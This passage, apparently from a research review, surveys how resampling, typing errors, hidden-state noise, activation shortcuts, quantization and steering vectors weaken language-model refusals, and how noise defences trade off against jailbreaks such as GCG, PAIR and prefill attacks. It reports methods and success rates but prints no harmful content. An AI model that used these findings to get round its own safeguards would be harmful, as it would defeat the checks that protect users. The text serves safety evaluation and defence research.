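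Larsen's test ran each request under 20 settings, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and 18% to 28% of the requests changed label at least once. Such a change, or flip, shows that one reply is an unreliable guide to how a model handles a request. It does not show that the model became more harmful, since a flip can be a single partial answer among 19 refusals or a single refusal among 19 harmful answers.

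The flip rate also depends on how replies are labeled. Averaged over the four models, it was 24.9% with the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply". It fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. For two of the models, Larsen had a second judge label the same replies. Keeping only the replies on which the judges agreed lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%, although this also removes some replies that really were borderline.

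Many of the flips involved copyright, where it is often unclear what a model should refuse. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By this measure, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The overall flip rate is therefore a poor measure of instability on the most dangerous requests, though the hacking figure is still high enough to matter.

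A higher temperature made the replies less predictable without making them more harmful on average. With five seeds at each temperature, the mean flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. But the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, though incoherent replies may account for that.

Unpredictability can still help someone who is free to ask again. Larsen found at least one complying reply in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. For half of these, the expected number of tries to get one was two or fewer. This estimate covers only combinations with at least one complying reply in 20, so it leaves out requests that models comply with more rarely.

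Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for those rarer failures in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plain harmful requests and sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, without changing the prompts.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one greedy reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
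|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A small error rate in the judge could distort these results. If it wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would be counted as producing a harmful reply even if the model had never given one. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests the judge makes far fewer mistakes than that on clear refusals. It may make more on other models' replies, so some of the higher figures could be too high.

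Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 look almost equally safe when each request gets one greedy reply, at 1.6% and 0.3%, but very different after 10,000 replies per request. A model can refuse nearly every time and still have a small chance of complying with most harmful requests, and a test with one reply per request will almost always miss that chance.

Angell and colleagues also measured how much the wording of a request affects this chance. They had another model, Grok 3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests. The paraphrases were not meant to get around the safety training. Some chances were too small to measure by ordinary sampling, so the researchers sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and weighted each reply based on how likely the original model was to produce it.

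Paraphrasing a request often changed the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most successful of 25 paraphrases raised it from about one in a million to 19%. A model wrote these paraphrases, so they aren't random noise. But the differences still support an important premise of the argument about typing errors, that versions of a request with much the same meaning can have very different chances of getting a harmful reply.

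### Typing errors and sampling together

Vega and colleagues also tested whether typing errors add anything when sampling is random. They gave each unaltered request 25 sampled replies instead of one greedy reply, to match the number of tries the noisy versions had. Most of the gains from typing errors disappeared, though randomly deleting characters still helped on some models. For an attacker with 25 tries, typing errors are therefore mostly a substitute for random sampling and help mainly when the temperature is fixed at zero.

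Hughes and colleagues found the opposite when they made the same kind of comparison with 500 tries at temperature 1. On three commercial models, random changes to the text succeeded on 24% to 68% of the requests, 3.5 to 22 times the rates from resampling the unaltered requests. Setting the temperature to zero made the altered requests only modestly less successful on most models. Across 10,000 versions, the success rate fell by anywhere from 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

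The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Hughes and colleagues used 20 times as many tries, combined several kinds of noise, and attacked models that almost never answered a plain request on the first try. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, provides a useful way to think about the difference by treating the two sources of chance separately. The probability that version a of request b gets a harmful reply is

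p = min(1, exp(−α − η/T))

where α is a resistance that belongs to the request, η is a further resistance drawn at random for each altered version, and T is the temperature. Sampling the same version again leaves η unchanged, while a new version draws a new η. If the unaltered request already has a fair chance of getting a harmful reply, 25 samples will probably find one and new versions add little. If that chance is close to zero, even 500 samples may all fail, and the attacker needs a version with a lower resistance.

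Biroli fitted this model mainly to experiments with noise on the embeddings, and a smaller test with character noise showed the same structure. The formula does not work for greedy decoding. For every version with a positive η, p approaches zero as T approaches zero, but Vega and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues both obtained many harmful replies at temperature zero.

The best evidence that typing errors make a harmful reply more likely comes from a follow-up by Hughes and colleagues. They took altered prompts that had succeeded once and sampled 100 more replies to each at temperature 1. On average, about 30% of the new replies were harmful. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46% were, compared with 0.6% for a single try at the unaltered requests. If the typing errors had only given the attacker more tries, the new replies would have been harmful about as rarely as replies to the unaltered requests.

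The effect is limited, since the models in the same follow-up still declined most of the time when given a successful prompt again. Hughes and colleagues also looked for features that distinguished the successful versions from the failed ones and found no clear pattern.

### Gains counted over many tries

One objection is that the largest gains come from comparing many tries with one, so they don't measure how likely a single misspelt request is to get a harmful answer. Maddula's results, based on one reply per prompt, suggest that on some models an unusual spelling can even make a harmful answer less likely.

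The objection is right about what the figures measure, but attackers can usually try again, so success over many tries is often the relevant risk. The successes were also not all one-off accidents. When Vega and colleagues required three harmful labels out of 25, a request counted as successful only if at least 12% of its versions received a harmful label.

Repeated tries are even less likely to explain the increase that Mia and colleagues measured, because a majority vote does not select the most harmful reply. The increase involved few requests, but if the vote worked as intended, most of the misspelt copies of those requests got harmful answers.

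## The case that it erodes safety: noise inside the model

Anyone who can send a prompt can add typing errors or ask again. Whoever runs the model can also add noise to its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. This noise leaves the text of a harmful request unchanged, so misspelt words cannot explain a harmful answer. The RESTA defence by Hase and colleagues also adds noise inside the model, but it does so before the first layer and takes a vote over several draws.

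Accidental damage is a larger concern than deliberate attack. Operators change a model's internal numbers for ordinary reasons, such as saving memory or adjusting its style, and they may not check afterwards whether it still refuses harmful requests. An attacker with this much access has better tools than random noise. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that someone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly.

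### Adding noise to the hidden states

An experimenter has to choose which layers get the noise, which tokens get it, and how strong it is. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, add noise at a single layer by replacing each hidden state x with

x + c · μ · v

where v is a random direction of length 1, μ is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.75, the noise is three quarters as long as a typical hidden state. They add it to every token of the prompt and the reply, apart from special markers such as the one that opens a turn.

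Other studies add noise at different tokens. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the user's prompt unchanged and adds noise before the model picks each token of its reply. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes noise that affects only one target sentence.

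Noise strength needs a common scale because hidden states are much longer in some models and layers than in others. Gu and colleagues rescale their noise to match the mean and spread of the hidden state. This also gives the noise the same length as the hidden state, so c = 1 in the formula above. By this measure, both studies use strong noise.

It also matters whether each token gets its own noise. In one design, the software draws fresh Gaussian noise at every position. In the other, used by Korznikov and colleagues, it draws one direction and adds it everywhere. Attention partly averages out the first kind but not the second. Suppose a later layer combines information from n earlier tokens, with weights a₁ to aₙ that add up to 1. If each token has independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the combination has variance

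σ² · Σaᵢ²

With equal weights, the variance of the combined noise is σ²/n, so over 100 tokens the typical size of the noise falls to a tenth. If every token instead has the same vector v added to it, the combination contains Σaᵢ · v, which equals v however many tokens there are, because the weights sum to 1.

This is a simplification, since real attention weights are uneven, the layers also rescale the hidden states, and nothing averages out the noise on the current token. But only the software's initial choice of the fixed direction is random. That direction then pushes every token the same way, including each new token of the reply, so the pushes never cancel.

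### Gaussian noise

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models. Harmful-output rates rose by up to 27%, and deeper safety tuning gave no extra protection. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, stayed largely intact. The abstract leaves unclear whether the 27% is in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. A starting rate of 10% would rise to 37% on the first reading and 12.7% on the second, so the figure is hard to compare with others.

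*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) gives more detail on how much noise a refusal can withstand. Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied shortcuts that speed up a model by computing its activations less exactly. The errors from these shortcuts looked like random noise centred on zero, so they simulated the errors by adding such noise to the MLP blocks. They tested ten safety-trained models on the 520 plain harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and raised the noise until the share of harmful replies peaked.

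The table shows the results at that peak for five of the models, with Gaussian noise added at the input to the MLP blocks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Harmful replies, no noise | Harmful replies, peak noise | Perplexity, no noise | Perplexity, peak noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 56.7% | 7.84 | 7.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 69.2% | 8.05 | 14.79 |
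| Phi-3 Mini | 0.0% | 82.6% | 6.71 | 24.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 73.2% | 6.13 | 6.40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 37.5% | 5.74 | 5.81 |

Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 32B stopped refusing many of the requests while predicting ordinary text almost as well as before. Shahani and colleagues likewise found that reasoning survives noise that weakens refusals. Zhang and colleagues say that Llama 3.1 8B also lost almost no usefulness, but its perplexity rose by 84%, and Phi-3 Mini's more than tripled.

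These rates are the worst that Zhang and colleagues found for each model, since they picked the noise level after seeing the results. Weaker noise does less harm. They also report noise strength in raw units, not relative to the size of the activations, so readers cannot tell from the table which model withstands noise best.

Gu and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time and tested each model on 100 AdvBench requests. With noise in the worst layer, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful replies to 45% of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 41%, although both had very low rates without noise. Counting every request that got a harmful reply with noise in any one of the layers raises the rates to 89% for Qwen and 96% for Llama. These higher rates are poor estimates of the risk from a single noisy run, because each request was tried many times, 28 in Qwen's case.

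Versions of the two models without safety training reached 55% and 69% in their worst layers. Noise in a single layer therefore removed much, but not all, of the protection from safety training.

The noise changed the model's next-token probabilities more at later positions in a reply, compared with the model without noise. Averaging across tokens cannot fully prevent this, because an opening "Sure" in place of "I can't" stays in the text even if the noise on the following tokens is harmless.

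### One random direction at every token

Korznikov and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They tried 1,000 random directions on each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, for a total of 100,000 replies per model. Without noise, the models complied with none of the requests. With noise in the middle layer, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time at c = 0.75, and Qwen2.5 7B did so 3.8% of the time at c = 0.5.

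These figures are averages over single draws, whereas most of the figures for typing errors count a success if any of several tries worked. The models used greedy decoding, so sampling added no randomness. At these noise strengths, the models kept most of their general ability. Llama, for example, lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

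The judge counted incoherent or repetitive replies as safe, so garbled text did not inflate the rates. People checked 100 of Llama's replies that the judge had labelled harmful and disagreed with six of the labels. Correcting for this would lower the 4.6% to about 4.3%, if the judge was equally accurate on all kinds of request. Nobody measured how many harmful replies the judge missed.

On Llama, 387 of the 1,000 directions drew harmful answers to at least five of the 100 requests, and on Qwen, 313 did. But a direction that worked on one category of request rarely worked on another. The categories also differed widely. With noise added to the model, Llama gave harmful answers to 13% of requests about fraud and deception, but to only 0.1% of those about economic harm.

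According to the abstract of the paper's first version, from 2025, random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The February 2026 version changed that range to between 1% and 13%. The range covers several models, and the averages for Llama and Qwen fall in its lower half.

Developers also add directions to the hidden states deliberately, to change a model's style or behaviour, a technique called activation steering. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tried 1,000 directions that stand for recognisable concepts, most of them harmless, such as brand identity. At a slightly later layer of Llama, these averaged 4.6%, the same as the random directions. The ones that harmed safety most overlapped little with the direction that Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusal, whereas *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that the loss of safety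 tracks the overlap with that direction.

### Which layers are most sensitive

Noise in late layers did the least damage in both studies that directly compared depths. Korznikov and colleagues found that harmful compliance on Llama 3.1 8B was highest with noise at layer 16, halfway through the model, and much lower with noise in later layers. Zhang and colleagues found that noise in the first few layers, the first four or five on most of their models, did nearly all the damage.

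The two results may be compatible. Korznikov and colleagues report testing three depths, at a third, a half and two thirds of the way through the model, so their results provide little evidence about the first four layers. Zhang and colleagues added noise to many layers at once and then left it out of the early ones. Noise added early passes through every later layer, which may amplify it, so removing noise from the early layers may have a larger effect than removing it from later ones.

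The most sensitive layer also depends on the model. Xu and colleagues, whose work on rounding is described below, reduced the precision of one layer at a time. Refusals fell most when that layer was the first in Qwen2.5 7B, the fourth in Mistral 7B and the 32nd of 48 in Yi 1.5 9B. An operator who protects the early layers of one model cannot assume the same layers matter in another.

### Why harmful answers rise and then fall

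Korznikov and colleagues also varied the strength of the noise on a single harmful request, again with 1,000 directions. Falcon3 7B gave harmful answers in 3% of runs at c = 0.75. The rate fell with stronger noise because the model's replies turned into nonsense, which the judge counted as safe. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 18% of runs at c = 2, the strongest noise tested, but its MMLU accuracy had started to fall above c = 0.75.

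Zhang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in every kind of model they tested. Their clearest figures come from a shortcut that sets the smallest activations to zero. The shortcut follows a fixed rule instead of adding random noise, but its errors have a similar effect. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B responded as the rule set more activations to zero.

| Activations set to zero | Harmful replies | Perplexity |
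|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 8.05 |
| 10% | 5.00% | 8.05 |
| 25% | 28.85% | 8.09 |
| 50% | 57.12% | 8.57 |
| 90% | 0.02% | 206.47 |

With half of its activations removed, the model answered more than half of the harmful requests, yet its perplexity rose by only 6%. With 90% removed, it gave almost no harmful answers because it could hardly write.

The shape follows from two things that a harmful answer requires. The model must fail to refuse, and it must still be able to write a usable answer. For noise of strength s,

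P(harmful answer) = P(no refusal) · P(usable answer, given no refusal)

Stronger noise makes the model more willing to help with harmful requests but less able to. If refusals fail before the ability to write does, the model is both willing and able to help over some range of noise strengths. Beyond that range, the harmful rate drops even though the refusals have not come back.

Testing at only one strength can therefore be misleading. Someone who tried only the 90% setting would find fewer harmful replies than in the original model and might conclude that the change had made it safer.

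### Rounding as accidental noise

Operators seldom add noise on purpose, but they routinely round a model's numbers. A number stored in 8 bits can take 256 values, and one stored in 4 bits only 16. As a rough pattern, rounding the weights to 8 bits changes refusals little, while rounding them to 4 bits makes several models less safe. However, *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that rounding can also strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and that 4-bit versions are sometimes as trustworthy as the original model or more so.

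Rounding to 8 bits can erode safety when the operator rounds activations instead of weights. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights of Llama 3.1 8B at full precision and rounded its activations to 8 bits, using two published methods. The share of harmful replies rose from 0.19% to 41.9% with one method and 33.5% with the other. Perplexity also rose, from 8.05 to 9.56 and 9.85, so these versions had lost some general ability.

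A third target for rounding is the key-value cache. For each earlier token, a model stores two lists of numbers per layer, called keys and values, so that attention can reuse them for every new token instead of recomputing them. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded only this cache in eleven models and counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance.

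| Model | Bits per number in the cache | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 58.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% |

Refusals often failed abruptly, and at a different precision in each model. Gemma kept almost all of its refusals at 3 bits and lost nearly all of them at 2. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, so a check of general ability would have missed the change in its refusals. Llama, by contrast, predicted ordinary text much worse at 3 bits but still refused.

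Some of these figures probably overstate the danger. Qwen's perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, so many of its replies at 4 bits may have been nonsense, and the measure has no category for that. The measure also counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so if rounding flips equal numbers of borderline requests each way, the score rises although the overall refusal rate stays the same.

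The choice of judge can also create an apparent effect. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) tested shrinking the cache by deleting most of its entries instead of rounding them. On 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5 3B, the refusal rate fell by 17.5 percentage points when measured by matching refusal phrases. A harmful-content classifier showed no change on the same replies, so the model was apparently still declining but in different words.

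Rounding in commercial serving software can also weaken refusals. Xu and colleagues found that simulated 8-bit rounding of the cache turned only 0.2% of Qwen's refusals into compliance. But two less precise 8-bit formats in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, turned 7.1% and 30.3% of the refusals into compliance.

### Comparing rounding with random noise in the weights

This evidence does not show whether rounding weakens refusals because it acts like random noise or because of the particular errors it makes. Kaya tested this by comparing 4-bit rounding of the weights with random changes of the same size in three small models (Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B).

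Kaya first measured the effect of 8-bit rounding, which altered the wording of most replies and changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of the requests in one test. Labels changed in both directions, however, and the overall rate of harmful replies did not shift significantly. Comparing the labels one request at a time would have made harmless rounding look like a safety problem.

Rounding to 4 bits affected the models differently. Kaya gave Qwen2.5 3B harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and rounding raised the share of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2%. Without those tokens, the full-precision model almost never complied and the increase was smaller. On 400 jailbreak prompts, rounding reduced Llama 3.2 3B's compliance from 45.0% to 34.8%. The rounded model also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious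 without getting better at recognising harm. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then built six versions of each of the two models that had changed, this time with random errors. Three used the real rounding errors in shuffled order, and three used Gaussian noise of matching size. On average, harmful compliance rose by 0.4 percentage points on Qwen2.5 3B and fell by 1.1 on Llama 3.2 3B, and both figures are compatible with no change. Individual versions varied much more. On Llama, one Gaussian version complied 6.5 points more often than the original, and one shuffled version complied 7.3 points less often.

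Reversing the sign of every real rounding error also reversed the sign of the estimated effect, to a fall of 3.0 points on Qwen2.5 3B and a rise of 3.7 on Llama, though neither was statistically significant alone. The effect grew roughly in proportion when Kaya scaled the real errors from half to twice their size. The effect of rounding on these models therefore depended on the direction of the weight changes, not only on their size.

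This is the best evidence against treating all internal noise as harmful to refusals. With only six draws per model, Kaya could have missed an average effect of two or three points, but would have noticed jumps as large as those Zhang and colleagues found with activation noise. Kaya also cites Peng and colleagues (2024), who found that a model stays safe on average under random changes to its weights up to a certain size.

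Larger changes may reduce safety more. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple noise in the weights or activations can substantially weaken a model's safety. Both findings could hold if refusals tolerate weight noise up to some strength and then begin to fail. Noise the size of 4-bit rounding would fall below that point on Kaya's two models, although an unlucky draw could still make a given copy of the model several points less safe.

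## Does noise break the attack or the refusal first?

The net effect of noise on a model's safety depends on whether jailbreaks or refusals fail at a lower noise strength, and on how many jailbreaks the model receives. A draw is one random perturbation and the reply it produces. Let h(x, s) be the chance that a draw at noise strength s gives a harmful reply to prompt x.

Noise mostly lowers h for an attacked prompt, where h starts high. For a plain harmful request to a well-trained model, h starts near zero, so any large change must be a rise. Very strong noise brings h down to zero in both cases because the model can no longer write a usable answer.

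The curves should also converge before that point, because once noise breaks the attack, only a noisy harmful request remains. A noise defence is therefore unlikely to do much better on attacked prompts than on harmful prompts without an attack.

Most studies measured how noise changes compliance with either attacked prompts or plain harmful requests, but not both. Robey and colleagues tested attacked prompts, where compliance started near its maximum, so the only large change noise could cause was a decrease. Korznikov and colleagues tested plain requests, where compliance started at its minimum, so noise could only increase it. The two results do not conflict because they come from different starting points.

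### How common attacks must be for noise to help

Take an invented example. Noise lowers h from 0.90 to 0.10 for attacked prompts and raises it from 0.01 to 0.06 for plain requests. If a share p of all harmful requests carries an attack, the average chance of a harmful reply is

without noise: 0.90p + 0.01(1 − p)

with noise: 0.10p + 0.06(1 − p)

The noise lowers the average only if 0.80p is greater than 0.05(1 − p), where p is the share of harmful requests that carry an attack. This requires p to exceed 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. Noise raises the average from 1.9% to 6.0% when p is 1%, and lowers it from 18.8% to 6.8% when p is 20%.

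If noise lowers h by F for attacked prompts and raises it by R for plain ones, the break-even share of attacked prompts is R/(R + F). Mia and colleagues' results give a rough estimate for SmoothLLM on Llama 3.1 8B, based on its replies after the vote. The defence lowered the average success rate of nine attacks by 14 percentage points and raised compliance with plain harmful requests by 5.5 points. It would therefore reduce harm only if more than about 28% of harmful requests carried an attack.

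The estimated break-even share depends heavily on the attack. It is about 14% if every attack is Cipher, which noise disrupts easily, and 73% if every attack is PAIR, although the drop in PAIR's success rate came from one request out of 50.

The formula also gives every harmful reply equal weight. People who build attacks may want more dangerous help than people who ask directly, which would justify using noise at a lower share of attacks. Operators may find that share hard to estimate, since a successful attack can go unnoticed.

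### Random noise on speech

In *SpeechGuard*, an early study of speech models, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) measured both curves. They built four models that listen to a spoken question and reply in text. They recorded people reading 180 harmful questions, each at two sampling rates, for a total of 360 recordings. Their attack used gradients to search for a tiny change to the sound wave that made the model start its reply by agreeing. Their defence added random noise to the recording once, with no vote.

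The table shows the share of recordings that got a harmful and relevant reply. The speech has a million times the power of the faint noise (60 decibels) and a thousand times the power of the stronger noise (30 decibels).

| Model | Attacked, no noise | Attacked, faint noise | Attacked, stronger noise | Plain, faint noise | Plain, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
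| FlanT5, first trained to transcribe speech | 90.9% | 8.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Mistral, first trained to transcribe speech | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| The same, with extra safety training on text | 93.9% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 5.0% | 7.3% |

In these models, the attack clearly broke first. Faint noise stopped more than 90% of the successful attacks while affecting at most 5% of plain requests. The attacks were very small changes. On the Mistral models, the faint noise had about six times the power of the average attack. The search stopped as soon as it found a harmful reply, so it did not select for attacks that would survive further changes.

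The plain and attacked columns are not fully comparable, because a plain recording counted as a failure if any of three draws produced a harmful reply. The last model's 5.0% failure rate therefore corresponds to between 1.7% and 5.0% per draw, which puts its break-even share under faint noise between 1.9% and 5.4%.

The plain figures may also overstate the damage because they cover only recordings that the model had first answered safely. For the last model, this excluded 58 of the 360 recordings. Most of those had received harmful answers, and noise may have turned some of those answers into refusals.

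SpeechGPT, a public speech model, did much worse. It gave harmful replies to 20% to 22% of the 158 recordings it had first answered safely when random noise was added to them. Attacks built on two of the other models succeeded against SpeechGPT on only 6% and 10%. Noise may not have caused all of the failures, because they were about as common with faint noise as with stronger noise. SpeechGPT may give different answers to borderline questions when asked again, and each recording had three tries.

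Peri and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the noise defence. These attackers could still get past it, but less often and only with changes that were easier to hear. The attack was therefore fragile partly because of how it was built.

### Typing errors that change replies in both directions

Studies of ordinary typing errors also find both effects. *Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) tests small, realistic changes to harmful queries, such as typos and paraphrases. It describes a "bidirectional instability" in open models, where some unsafe replies also turned into refusals.

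David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, counted the changes in each direction. They gave three models 50 harmful requests, first unaltered and then with two levels of typing errors. The light version had about three small errors, mostly near the end, and the heavy version had a neighbouring-key error in every second word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the replies in 294 pairs.

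In 27 of the pairs (9.2%), the model switched between refusing and complying. It switched to refusing in 12 and to complying in 15. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time, so these results do not show that typing errors made the models less safe on average.

Heavy errors caused most of the changes in the models' replies. David and colleagues report rates for heavy errors of 20% on Llama 3.1 8B, 16% on Gemma 4 E4B and 8% on Qwen3 8B. They present these as compliance rates, but the rates add up to about 22 replies, and only 15 replies moved towards compliance. The rates probably include changes in both directions, which would leave only about five changes from light errors.

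These results complicate the simple picture of plain requests, because some replies moved towards refusal. The models must therefore have complied with at least some of the unaltered requests. If a model sometimes answers a request, h can move in either direction.

Averages can also hide which requests are fragile. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found high overall refusal rates in two GPT-4-series models, but for 27.7% of its base prompts, at least one of 25 altered versions got past GPT-4o's refusal. That figure alone is not evidence that some prompts are especially weak, because a uniform 1.3% chance for every version of every prompt would give about the same result. The difference between kinds of request is better evidence, since requests for malware code never got past a refusal, while requests for written text did so significantly more often.

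### Random directions that restore a refusal

Random noise inside the model broke refusals in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, but it can also restore them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied the prefill jailbreak, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, and used a similar random direction as a control. Under this attack, the model refused at most 7% of harmful requests. Adding a random direction while the model replied raised the refusal rate to 14% on average.

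Refusal rates ranged from 0% to 60% across the 24 random directions. A direction linked to harmful content restored refusals more reliably, in 48% of cases. At another layer and strength, the harm direction averaged 33% and random directions averaged 16%. Random directions therefore had some effect, but most of the gain came from using the harm direction.

*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that its method could always find some noise on the embeddings that made the model refuse, whatever the jailbreak. This suggests that attacked prompts have refused versions nearby. But a noise defence also needs random noise to trigger refusals often enough, and the result does not show how often it would.

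### A narrow lead in the first words

One explanation for fragile refusals is that a model often chooses between refusing and complying in the first few tokens of its reply, and that refusal wins by only a small amount. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured this lead at the first output token as

m = (highest score of any refusal token) − (highest score of any compliance token)

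A positive m means refusal is ahead. The researchers then fine-tuned safety-trained models on just 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests the models answered rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The refusal score still grew through the later layers, but the compliance score grew earlier and ended higher. Giving the model a fixed refusal-style opening cut the rate of harmful answers by 50% without changing any weights. The model could apparently still detect the harm but no longer acted on it.

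Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found a similar effect when they added directions to the hidden states for harmless purposes. One direction made models more willing to answer harmless questions, and another made them write in JSON. Both made the models easier to jailbreak, with success rates reaching almost 99% in some cases. Token probabilities changed most in the first few output tokens. A JSON reply usually opens with a bracket, which may make the model less likely to begin with a refusal such as "I'm sorry".

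Both studies made directed changes, so they do not show how often a random push would overcome the lead. A simple model helps here. Suppose that noise shifts m by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the model complies whenever m falls below zero. Then

h = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With m = 3, a plain request has a 0.1% chance of a harmful reply at σ = 1 and a 6.7% chance at σ = 2. An attacked prompt with m = −1 has an 84% chance at σ = 1 and a 69% chance at σ = 2.

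In this model, the rate for attacked prompts never falls below 50%, however strong the noise is. But the observed rates under SmoothLLM and *SpeechGuard* were close to zero. So besides scattering the lead at random, noise must remove the push that the attack provided, returning m to roughly its value for a plain request.

We have good reason to expect noise to break a GCG attack before it breaks the refusal, because a few errors can stop the adversarial suffix from pushing the model to comply. To break the refusal of a plain request, noise must either happen to overcome the model's tendency to refuse or obscure the words that reveal the harm. A fluent role play keeps much of its influence despite typing errors. The scattering effect may still explain why borderline requests flip in both directions between refusal and compliance.

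The position of an error may also matter. David and colleagues measured how far a typing error in a harmless prompt rotated the hidden state at the end of the user's message, just before the reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, an error ten tokens earlier rotated it by 4.7 degrees. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees, while the states for two different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart on average. If the first output tokens decide whether the model refuses, errors near the end of a request should weaken refusals more than errors near the start. Many errors throughout the text could also add up.

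Many failures probably occur because refusal is only slightly more likely than compliance at the start of a reply, but a model can also start to refuse and then comply. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along a direction for "brand identity", some replies opened with a safety disclaimer and then gave the harmful answer.

### Overlap with a refusal direction

A second explanation is that harmful pushes happen to oppose the single direction that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusal. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

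This explanation works well for directions built for a purpose. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested steering vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Overlap with the refusal direction accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in how much each vector changed the attack success rate in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Removing the overlapping part from the vectors weakened their effect, so the relationship is probably causal.

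Those figures come from one simple attack, chosen because it showed the relationship most clearly, and the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. The figures also may not apply to random noise. Unlike a random vector, a vector for sycophancy comes from differences between real activations, so it is likely to lie along directions that the model uses.

In d dimensions, the overlap between a random direction and any fixed direction is close to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

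√(2/(πd))

Hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so the average overlap between a random direction and the refusal direction is about 0.012. Even the largest of 1,000 random overlaps would usually be only about 0.05. At the noise strength Korznikov and colleagues used, c = 0.75, a typical random direction therefore moves the hidden state along the refusal direction by about 0.9% of the state's length, and half of the time this movement is towards refusal.

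So random noise is unlikely to break refusal mainly by cancelling the refusal direction, unless the margin along that direction is extremely small. It more likely disrupts other calculations that refusal depends on, such as recognising that the request is harmful.

Korznikov and colleagues tested directions for recognisable concepts, and the results fit the same conclusion. The 30 most harmful directions had a mean similarity to the refusal direction of 0.027. The seven worst, for which the paper lists individual values, had similarities of mixed sign with an average absolute value of 0.013, almost exactly what chance would give. The worst drew harmful answers to 35 of the 100 requests with a similarity of only 0.005.

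Refusal may also depend on several directions, as other researchers have argued, but random noise would still not align strongly with a handful of them. A random direction in d dimensions typically has an overlap of √(k/d) with a space of k directions, so in 4,096 dimensions it would take 41 separate directions to raise the overlap to 0.1.

Some evidence suggests that the successful random directions have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues combined several of them into one, which on average drew harmful answers to new requests about four times as often as a fresh random direction. If n directions share a small component and otherwise differ at random, combining them multiplies the shared component by about √n, so an overlap too small to notice in any one direction could become important. The experiment does not identify the shared component.

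### Suppression and ability

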